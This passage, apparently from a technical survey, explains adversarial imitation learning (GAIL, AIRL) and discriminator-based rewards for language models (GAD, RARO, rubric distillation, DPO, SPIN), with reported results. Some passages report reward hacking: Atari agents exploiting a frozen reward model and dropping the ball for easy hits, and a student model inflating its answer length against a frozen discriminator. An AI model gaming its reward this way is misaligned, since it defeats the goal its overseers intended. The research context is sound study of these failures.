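The classification loss also determines how much each negative counts. It lowers the reward of an agent trajectory with a weight of D. With the optimal discriminator from the running example, the weight is 0.80 for each sampled A and 0.14 for each sampled C, so the loss most strongly lowers the reward of negatives that resemble the expert's behavior and has little effect on obviously bad ones. This does not harm A's reward as long as training continues to include demonstrations. Each demonstration of A raises the reward with a weight of only 0.20, but these demonstrations are four times as frequent as the agent's samples of A, so the two effects cancel.

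One could instead train a policy with known probabilities to maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations directly. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training can still be worthwhile when the policy is too simple to copy the expert exactly. Maximum likelihood then spreads probability over everything the expert did and over much of what lies in between. For example, if the expert sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy may go straight through the middle. Adversarial training tends to reproduce less of the expert's variety but also produces fewer absurd trajectories.

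### Generative adversarial imitation learning

If the goal is only to act like the expert, learning an explicit reward may be unnecessarily indirect. Ho and Ermon (2016) prove in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning with no restrictions on the reward, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, produces a policy that encounters every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. These frequencies are called the *occupancy measure*.

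Exact matching is a bad goal when there are only a few demonstrations, since it would forbid every state that happens to be missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which a classifier can estimate. Their algorithm, known as GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator to give the expert's state-action pairs a higher D and the agent's pairs a lower one.
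3. Use −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward for each step and make a small reinforcement learning update, with a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one in KL divergence.

(In the paper, D is the probability that the agent produced the pair, so the same reward appears there as −log D.)

Every step the agent takes is presumed to be a negative. If a simulated robot walks well for 200 steps and then trips, the 200 good steps are labeled negative too. Good behavior makes up a larger share of the negatives as the agent improves, and Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue for treating the agent's behavior as unlabeled instead. Reinforcement learning partly makes up for the crude labels by adding up rewards over time. An action the expert never took can still be worth taking if it leads back to states the expert visits, which is how GAIL avoids the accumulating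 errors of behavioral cloning.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On most of the other physics-heavy tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70%. Behavioral cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL's main drawback is how much the agent must practice. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note that GAIL can learn from 200 steps of expert data but may need as many as 25 million steps of the agent's own experience.

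The experts in these tests were agents trained on each task's true reward, so the assumption that their demonstrations were better than the imitator's behavior was about as safe as it could be, at least until the imitator performed as well as they did.

### Recovering a reward that works elsewhere

GAIL leaves its user with a policy and no usable reward, since the discriminator ends up at 1/2 everywhere when the imitation succeeds. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward they could use to train a new agent after the environment had changed. They started from Finn and colleagues' discriminator but applied it to single steps, because the version for whole trajectories overfitted badly. On a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the whole-trajectory version scored −671, against 1,840 for theirs and 1,811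 for the expert. Their discriminator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the current policy. At the optimum D is again 1/2, but this now implies that f equals log π_E(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action in that state. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, f still contains information after training.

The information is unsuited to a new environment. It is the log p of the previous section, applied to single actions, and it reflects the expert's habits. If the expert always turned left to get around a wall, f rewards turning left, even after someone moves the wall.

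The underlying difficulty is *reward shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The intermediate values of Φ cancel along any path, so the optimal policy stays the same and no amount of expert behavior can show whether the bonus is there. But if f attaches the bonus to particular actions, and those actions later lead to different states, the values no longer cancel.

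Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms can absorb any shaping, which leaves g to represent the reward. They call the method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable effects, and chains of links connect all the environment's states. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step. Text generation fails this last condition if the state is the text so far, because no text can turn into both a three-token text and a four-token text by adding one token.

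In a maze whose wall had been moved, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently got the agent to the goal. In a harder test, AIRL learned a reward from a four-legged "ant", two of whose legs were then shrunk and disabled. An agent trained on the AIRL reward scored 130 by turning around and crawling on its remaining legs. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. The learned reward therefore transferred, but performance was well below that achieved with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states also hurt performance when nothing changed, reducing the imitator's score on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892.

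For plain imitation, the additions don't seem to help. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of settings. The h terms made little difference to performance, and including π in the discriminator made it significantly worse, mainly because it worked badly with one of the reinforcement learning algorithms. They didn't test transfer, which Fu and colleagues had designed these parts for.

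### How the sign of the reward affects episode length

Three common rewards computed from a discriminator's output D are −log(1 − D), as in GAIL; log D; and the logit log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL. All three rise with D, so each gives the higher reward to whichever of two steps looks more like the expert's. But they can rank two trajectories in opposite orders, because −log(1 − D) is always positive, log D is always negative and the logit can be either.

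Consider an agent learning to walk, so clumsy at first that the discriminator gives each of its steps a D of 0.3. It can fall over after 10 steps, which ends the episode, or stagger on for 1,000. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | Per step | Falls after 10 steps | Staggers for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.36 | 3.6 | 357 |
| log D | −1.20 | −12 | −1,204 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −0.85 | −8.5 | −847 |

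An agent maximizes the first reward by staying upright and the other two by falling over at once. The discriminator rated every step the same, so this difference comes entirely from the sign of the reward. After an episode ends, the agent collects zero, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. The logit can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the agent, so most logit rewards are negative too.

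Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn from the sign of the reward alone. They used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the reward −log(1 − D) was always 0.69 per step, and trained a one-legged hopping robot on it. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioral cloning without using any demonstrations. A good result on a walking task with −log(1 − D) is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

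The same bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent steps back once, following the path 1, 2, 1, 2, goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in each path, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations and earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. In two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible, an agent with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

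They fix this by having the discriminator score the end of an episode as well. After an episode ends, the agent enters an *absorbing state* that repeats forever and has its own learned reward. If experts rarely fall, the absorbing state is common among the agent's samples and rare among the demonstrations, so its reward is low. If experts finish early and the agent takes longer, the state's reward is high. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

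Later comparisons fit this account. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li (2021) report that −log(1 − D) matched or exceeded the expert's score on the Ant, Hopper and Walker2d tasks, while log D and the logit both scored close to zero. Wang and Li consider this to conflict with Kostrikov and colleagues, but the agent does better on all three tasks by staying upright, so the bias of −log(1 − D) toward longer episodes happens to help. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where an agent can't end the episode early, the three rewards did about equally well.

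Making the reward positive isn't enough even on the walking tasks. Wang and Li also tried a reward of exp(D), which ranges from 1 to 2.7 per step. It scored about zero on Ant, while a reward of D itself matched the expert. They suspect that giving clearly wrong steps a reward of at least 1 harms early training.

Orsini and colleagues tested the explanation by running the same rewards with and without absorbing states. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on tasks with variable episode lengths, but adding them removed this advantage. The logit then worked best with demonstrations from another trained agent, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human demonstrations.

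Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because human behavior can be impossible to match exactly. Their human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, while the agents always had to act for 200 steps. With a perfect discriminator, the logit reward carries an infinite penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind −log(1 − D) keeps the penalty finite. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so the pattern may not be general. They also note that people sometimes sit idle while they think about the next move. Idling is then the most common action in that state, so a reward based on relative frequency encourages the agent to do nothing.

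### Demonstration clips as automatic winners

Ibarz and colleagues used both presumed and judged negatives. Their agents learned nine Atari games from human demonstrations and comparisons between short clips of play, without access to the score. In most runs, including all those with automatic labels, a program with access to the score made the comparisons instead of a person.

The agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations. The team then recorded it playing and drew 500 pairs of clips from the recordings for the annotator to judge. They also matched each of the 1,000 clips in those pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and labeled the demonstration as better, so k judged pairs gave 2k extra pairs without more work from the annotator. The demonstration would be labeled as better even if it showed the player crossing an empty room while the agent's clip showed it picking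 up a key.

The team labeled only this early play automatically. During the rest of training, the annotator judged another 6,300 pairs of clips, all from the agent's own play, so the share of automatic labels fell from two-thirds to about 13%. Limiting automatic labels to early play made it fairly safe to assume that the demonstrations were better. On Pong and Enduro, the agents eventually played better than the demonstrators, so automatic labels on their later games would often have been wrong.

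The extra pairs improved performance on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which all require long exploration before any points appear. On Private Eye, learning from comparisons performed much worse than pure imitation unless the automatic labels were included. One likely reason is that in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge most pairs of clips contain no points, so the annotator declares a tie. An automatic label always marks one clip as preferred, and in these games the demonstrators were far better than the agents.

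The automatic labels made no significant difference on most other games, and they hurt performance on Breakout. The Breakout demonstrators averaged 38 points and never used the strongest strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the harm to these low-quality demonstrations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Pong demonstrators lost by an average of 8 points and the agents with automatic labels still won by 19.

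Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether the reward model from the most successful run on each game could, once frozen, train a new agent from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the two together in any game, and it worked much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward kept climbing while their actual score collapsed. The automatic labels had helped in these same three games, but the experiment doesn't show that those labels caused the loopholes. The team points to small errors in the timing of predicted rewards, which an agent can exploit by repeating the right moment.

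Exploits didn't last when the reward model kept learning during training. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it soon appeared in the clips sent for comparison, and the annotator preferred the other clip. This works only if the annotator's preferences match the intended goal. In runs with human annotators, who judged only the agents' own clips, the annotators prioritized hitting the ball in Breakout and Pong, and the agents sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

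GAIL can close loopholes of this kind without an annotator, because its discriminator lowers the reward for anything the agent does more often than the demonstrators do. It would also lower the reward for a useful strategy that the agent discovered but the demonstrators didn't use, such as tunneling in Breakout.

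## Discriminators as rewards for language models

GAIL's cycle needs few changes to work on text. A language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a discriminator learns to score reference answers above them, and the model learns to write answers that score higher. The next round starts with fresh answers. Most versions score only the finished answer, so rewards don't add up over steps, and their sign can't favor long or short answers the way it favored long or short episodes.

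### Why gradients can't pass through sampled tokens

In an image GAN, the generator's output changes smoothly with its parameters. A small change to a parameter slightly changes every pixel, and therefore the discriminator's score. The chain rule then gives the direction in which to update the generator's parameters.

A language model's parameters set the probability of each token, and a random draw picks one. If a small change to the parameters raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.70 to 0.71, the same random draw almost always picks the same token as before, and occasionally picks a different one. The discriminator's score therefore stays the same or jumps, so its slope with respect to the parameters is zero or undefined.

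The average score is still smooth, because it is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all answers and π changes smoothly. Its gradient is

average of r(y) × ∂log π(y) over answers that the policy generates

*Policy gradient* methods estimate this average from samples. They need only the discriminator's score, not its gradient, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on which answers are sampled. Subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the noise without changing the average gradient, because ∂log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

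### Group-relative advantages

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gets that constant from the samples themselves. It draws a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and gives each answer an *advantage*:

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how far one batch can move each token's probability and usually keeps the KL penalty. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves memory and computation by not using one, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out in its survey of self-distillation.

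Suppose the model in the capital-of-Australia example writes ten answers in its usual proportions, with two of A (correct, demonstrators' style), five of B (correct, model's style) and three of C (wrong). Their log-ratio rewards of 1.39, −1.20 and −1.79 give a group mean of −0.86 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so the advantages are 1.95 for A, −0.30 for B and −0.81 for C. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary constant that a pairwise loss leaves in each prompt's scores.

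Dividing by the standard deviation can cause trouble because it removes the scale of the scores. If half of the answers score 0.501 and the other half 0.499, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as if the scores had been 1 and 0. A discriminator that barely distinguishes the answers can therefore move the policy as much as one that separates them completely.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO also typically applies the same advantage to every token of an answer. In answer B, the word "Canberra", the cheerful opening and the bullets all get −0.30. Separating the content from the style requires contrasts with other answers over many samples.

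### Which samples should the reward model compare?

In an early attempt to learn a reward from demonstrations, Sun and van der Schaar (2024, *InverseRLignment*) trained a reward model only once and used it to pick the best of several answers from a fine-tuned model. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for prompts that test harmlessness and helpfulness. The trained models were small, with GPT-2 used for harmlessness and a two-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness.

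A classifier trained with GPT-4's answers as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives can tell them apart by GPT-4's characteristic wording and format alone. Sun and van der Schaar expected negatives from the fine-tuned model to make this problem worse. Fine-tuning has already narrowed the gap in quality, so wording and format account for more of the remaining difference.

The paper recommends leaving the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. The positives are samples from the fine-tuned model, and the negatives are samples from the same model before fine-tuning. This pairing gave the best results of the three pairings when existing public reward models scored the selected answers, and it matched or beat a reward model trained on preference data. GPT-4 also compared the selected answers with the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones. The selected answers won 68%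 of comparisons and lost 18% on harmlessness, and won 93% and lost 3% on helpfulness. These win rates may have been raised by the fact that the answers imitate GPT-4's own.

The ideal classifier for separating the fine-tuned model's samples from the initial model's outputs the log of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the initial model's. Anyone with both models can compute this log ratio without training a classifier. It measures how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each answer, so it misses any differences between the fine-tuning data and the initial model's samples that fine-tuning couldn't reproduce.

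Style that the model has copied still affects the reward. If fine-tuning moves the model in the running example halfway toward the demonstrators, it writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.50, 0.325 and 0.175. The rewards are then 0.92, −0.43 and −0.54, so B, the correct answer in the old style, scores only slightly higher than C, the wrong answer.

### Alternating between reward and policy

In each training round of *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) pair demonstrations with new samples from the current policy, train the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and then train the policy on the new reward.

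The first experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. The demonstrations were 10,000 summaries from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the policy had one billion. After supervised fine-tuning, the small model's summaries beat the large model's in 24% of comparisons, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Further rounds raised this to 33%. The reward model also agreed more often with human preferences it had never been trained on. Human judgments still had an indirect influence, because the large model had been trained on them.

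In a second experiment, Zeng, Liu and colleagues used UltraChat, the same model-written dialogues that Chen and colleagues used. They tested the reward model on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where one answer is known to be better and guessing gets 50%. Average accuracy rose from 56% for the starting model to 70% after two rounds. Accuracy rose from 37% to 80% on ordinary chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning, but fell from 62% to 49% on safety, no better than guessing. One plausible reason is that UltraChat contains few dangerous requests, so its demonstrations rarely include refusals.

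The policy improved too, from 5.4 to 6.6 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored on a ten-point scale. In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues' self-play method, which trains no separate reward model, reached 6.2 in its first round but dropped to 3.3 in its second.

### Generative adversarial distillation

*Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial product that returns only text, the student can't match its probabilities token by token, and the usual fallback is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a discriminator, in a method called generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

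The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns its state at the last token into a score. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers. The discriminator trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on eight pairs, each containing the teacher's single answer and one of the student's. The student trains with GRPO, which uses the eight scores as rewards.

Before this starts, both models warm up for one pass over the data. The student does supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Without the student's warm-up, the teacher's answers are too easy to recognize. Without the discriminator's warm-up, its feedback is too poor to help. In that case, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, compared with 49.2 for plain fine-tuning and 50.8 for the full method.

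The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. To grade a student, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and scored the student's answer against it. The table gives average scores for students from the Qwen2.5 family on 500 held-out prompts. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Student size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
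| 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning left the largest student's scores unchanged or lowered them slightly, while GAD raised them by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers to those of the fine-tuned students in most comparisons.

Some of this gain may come from length, since judges often favor longer answers. After GAD, the largest student's answers on the main test averaged 439 tokens, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. Perfect imitation of the teacher would not produce this increase. All five students trained with GAD wrote longer answers on this test, although Ye and colleagues describe the method as preserving the student's original answer lengths.

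In theory, a classifier that scores single answers and a Bradley-Terry model both have the log density ratio as their ideal output, but switching to the single-answer loss lowered the smallest student's score by a full point. Pairing answers to the same prompt probably makes the ratio easier to learn from limited data. A discriminator larger than the student gave slightly worse results, although Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, found that larger judges help on problems with checkable answers.

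GAD's KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001. With a frozen log-ratio reward, a weight of 1 would make the student a copy of the teacher, but a weight this small lets the student drift toward whatever scores highest. GAD therefore depends on retraining the discriminator to keep the student close to the teacher. Ye and colleagues tested training without this step by training a discriminator on a fine-tuned student's answers, freezing it, and using it as the reward. Within about 300 steps, the student's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

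### Learning to reason from expert answers

Supervised fine-tuning has a different problem when a model should reason before it answers. The expert data may contain only final answers, and many chains of reasoning can lead to the same one. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all of these chains, which has too many terms to compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which instead learns a reward for answers and lets the policy find its own reasoning.

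They look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert answers most probable. With a KL penalty, the log-probability of an answer under that policy is

log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. The first term doesn't depend on the reward. The derivative of the second is ∂r/β. The derivative of log Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) × ∂r/β, divided by Z(x). But π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) is just the best policy's probability for y, so this is the average of ∂r/β over the best policy's own answers. The gradient over the whole dataset is therefore

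(1/β) × (average of ∂r over expert answers − average of ∂r over the policy's answers)

Zeng, Liu and colleagues derive the same expression with β = 1. It has the same form as the gradient for energy-based models, so here too the minus sign doesn't mean anyone found the policy's answers worse.

Strictly, the second average requires a policy that has fully adapted to the current reward. Cai and colleagues instead use the current policy and keep updating both the policy and the reward. If the policy were fixed, this gradient would never reach zero. In the running example, it would keep raising A's score and lowering B's and C's without limit.

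The reward comes from a *critic*, a language model that reasons about an answer and then labels it "expert" or "policy". If r is the probability of the label "expert", the gradient above becomes an ordinary policy gradient for the critic, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. The policy gets a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert". GRPO can train both the critic and the policy.

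### Why a forced choice turns into noise

This first version worked poorly, and it gets worse as the policy improves. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's and look the same, the critic does no better than chance. In a group of 16 answers, about eight get a reward of 1 and eight get 0 at random. The effects cancel out on average, but each update makes a random half of the answers more likely and the other half less likely. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is largest when both are equally likely, so the noise peaks when the policy already matches the expert.

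The reward is noisy because the critic gives a sampled verdict. If it instead gave every answer a probability of exactly one half, all the advantages would be zero and no harm would be done. Showing the critic the expert's answer alongside the policy's makes its task easier, but it still has to guess if it must pick one of two equally good answers.

Cai and colleagues therefore have the critic compare the two answers and allow it to declare a tie. In the math experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's. Guessing between two indistinguishable answers gives 0.50 on average, which is less than the reward for a tie, so the critic should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure that the answer is the expert's. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. If every comparison ends in a tie,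 every answer gets 0.6 and the policy stops changing.

The critic can declare a tie instead of calling a good answer worse, but it earns the full reward only for identifying the expert's answer, not for judging quality. If the policy writes a better poem than the expert, a critic that picks the policy's poem gets no reward.

The same language model generates answers and judges them, and each training batch contains both answers and verdicts. Sharing weights saves memory, and a training step takes only 15% to 32% longer than when a program checks the answers. It may also help the model learn, since accuracy on math problems fell from 41.3% to 39.4% when separate models did the two tasks.

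### What RARO achieved

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath contains varied math problems with known final answers. For poetry, the experts were published poets, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem or the original was better.

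| Task and model size | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

RARO beat the best method without a verifier (a program that checks the answer) by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. The baselines included supervised fine-tuning and a reward based on the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer after its own reasoning.

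DeepMath suits this kind of training unusually well. An expert answer may be as short as "y = x", which leaves little room for differences in style. A policy answer that differs from it in substance is usually wrong, and one that agrees should be scored as a tie. Discriminators don't always pick up correctness so easily. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that a discriminator's score alone did not make a model's bug fixes more accurate.

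RARO's critic can also rank the policy's own answers against each other, which a density ratio can do badly. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments among 16 answers to each problem, with the critic picking the winner of each match. On DeepMath, the tournament winners were correct 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for single answers from the same seven-billion-parameter model, so the critic had learned something about correctness in math. On poetry, the tournament left the win rate, as judged by GPT-5, at 25.0%, so the critic's preferences did little to identify better poems by that measure.

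Removing the tie option reduced DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6% for the smallest model. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference is about as large as its own standard error. The reasoning about noise therefore supports ties more strongly than this result does. Removing the side-by-side comparison lowered accuracy more, to 36.9%, and made the policy's rewards much more erratic.

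Ties can also hide errors. After about 150 training steps, the critic labeled roughly 70% of comparisons as ties, but even the fully trained model solves only 41% of the test problems. If the training problems are about as hard, many of those ties involved wrong answers that the critic couldn't distinguish from right ones. When Cai and colleagues had the critic give its verdict without reasoning first, it labeled every comparison a tie and the policy stopped learning.

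Poetry training was less stable, with the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillating. Cai and colleagues compare this to GAN discriminators that rely on temporary quirks of the generator. The tie reward may also have contributed. It was 0.50 for poetry, the same as the expected reward for guessing, so declaring a tie gave the critic no advantage when it couldn't tell the poems apart.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

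A reward can use the teacher's answers without training a model to rank them above the student's. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher reads four of its own answers to a prompt and eight of the student's, then writes a *rubric* of 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5. In a separate step, the teacher checks each student answer against every criterion, without seeing the reference answers or being told who wrote the answer. The reward for GRPO is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

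One problem is to find the values of n for which n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. There are none, because the expression is always odd. One student answer factored the expression correctly but didn't prove the general claim, and it earned 17 of 22 points. Another contained an invented derivation and a guess of 337, and it earned 5. When the teacher instead gave each answer a single overall score, the first got 0.70 and the second got 0.55.

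A student answer can earn the full reward here, however often the student writes it. If the only criterion for the capital of Australia were that the answer names Canberra, A and B would both score 1 and C would score 0. The choice of criteria still partly presumes that the teacher's answers are better. The teacher is instructed to look for merits that its own answers consistently show and the student's lack, and to write a rubric that the student is expected to fail more often than not. The instructions also forbid criteria that reward copying the teacher's wording or method, and warn that any of the teacher's answers may be wrong.

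With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the method raised a four-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, from 24.2% to 65.0%. GAD reached only 27.5% in the same comparison. Hong and colleagues suspect that the student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could immediately tell their answers apart, and its scores then gave little information about which student answers were better.

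But most of the advantage over GAD doesn't come from the rubric. The student reached 62.5% when GPT-5.2 scored each answer without a rubric. With or without the rubric, a much stronger model judges the answers, whereas GAD's discriminator normally starts as a copy of the student and has to learn what to look for from the source labels.

Hong and colleagues also found that telling the judge who had written each answer lowered the final accuracy to 61.8%. Writing the rubric from one teacher answer instead of four lowered it to 47.1%, below the 60.8% from a rubric based on the question alone. A rubric based on one answer can favor that answer's method and penalize students who solve the problem another way.

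## Preference training with the model's own answers as the rejected ones

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the policy must keep generating answers during training, and those answers must be scored. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on single answers. Several methods use DPO or a close variant, with reference answers as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones.

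### The implicit reward

Zeng and colleagues derive DPO from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the normalizing sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that difference. Substituting the expression into the loss gives

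−log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

This is the DPO loss. It contains the policy π and the frozen starting model π₀, but no reward model. π₀ is usually called the *reference model* (the name is unrelated to reference answers). β log(π/π₀) is the *implicit reward*, which is positive for answers the policy writes more often than the reference model and negative for those it writes less often.

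At the start of training, π equals π₀, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The reward gap is then only 0.14, and the loss has fallen only to 0.63.

DPO needs less memory than reinforcement learning and no sampling during training, but the two don't give the same results. In one comparison that Zeng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 rated a PPO-trained model's answers better 42% of the time and a DPO model's better 30% of the time, with the rest tied. DPO's implicit reward can also rank answers poorly. In Zeng and colleagues' own test on RewardBench, it averaged 51%, barely better than guessing, while a separate reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss averaged 71%.

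The DPO loss does not depend on where the rejected answer came from. In ordinary preference data, a person or a strong model has compared the two answers, so the rejected one was judged worse. The same code also runs without errors on pairs that nobody has compared.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues use such pairs in a method called SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. It starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and repeats four steps:

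1. Sample one answer to each prompt from the current model, q.
2. Pair it with the reference answer, labeling the reference answer chosen and the sample rejected.
3. Train a new model π on these pairs with the DPO loss, using q as the reference model and a weight λ in place of β.
4. Make π the current model.

Chen and colleagues present this as a game between a classifier, which distinguishes reference answers from the model's answers, and a generator, which writes answers that the classifier can't distinguish from reference answers. A GAN uses two networks for this, but SPIN needs only one because training the classifier also trains the generator. The classifier's score is λ log(π/q), and the best policy for that score, with a KL penalty of weight λ toward q, is q × exp(log(π/q)), which equals π.

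The SPIN paper calls SPIN and DPO fundamentally different because SPIN needs no preference data, runs in rounds and works with other loss functions. But with the logistic loss the paper used, Zeng and colleagues seem right to describe each round as building a synthetic preference dataset and running DPO on it.

Chen and colleagues used Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset, and took 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's samples, which made 100,000 pairs. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight GPUs. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

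| | Open LLM Leaderboard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | – |

One more pass of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the leaderboard average to 57.23, so the model had little left to gain from the reference answers alone. Training the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged gave an average of 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the judged pairs after the last round of SPIN, the average rose further, to 64.05.

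More than three-quarters of SPIN's total gain came from two of the six tests. Scores rose by 12 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by 11 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They fell by about a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The sample answers suggest that the model picked up both substance and habits. Asked about commuters in Southampton, it originally gave precise but doubtful percentages and ranked cars first, which is probably correct. After further training, it opens with a disclaimer about current data, as the reference answer does, and gives no percentages. It now names public transport as the most popular choice and mentions cars only at the end.

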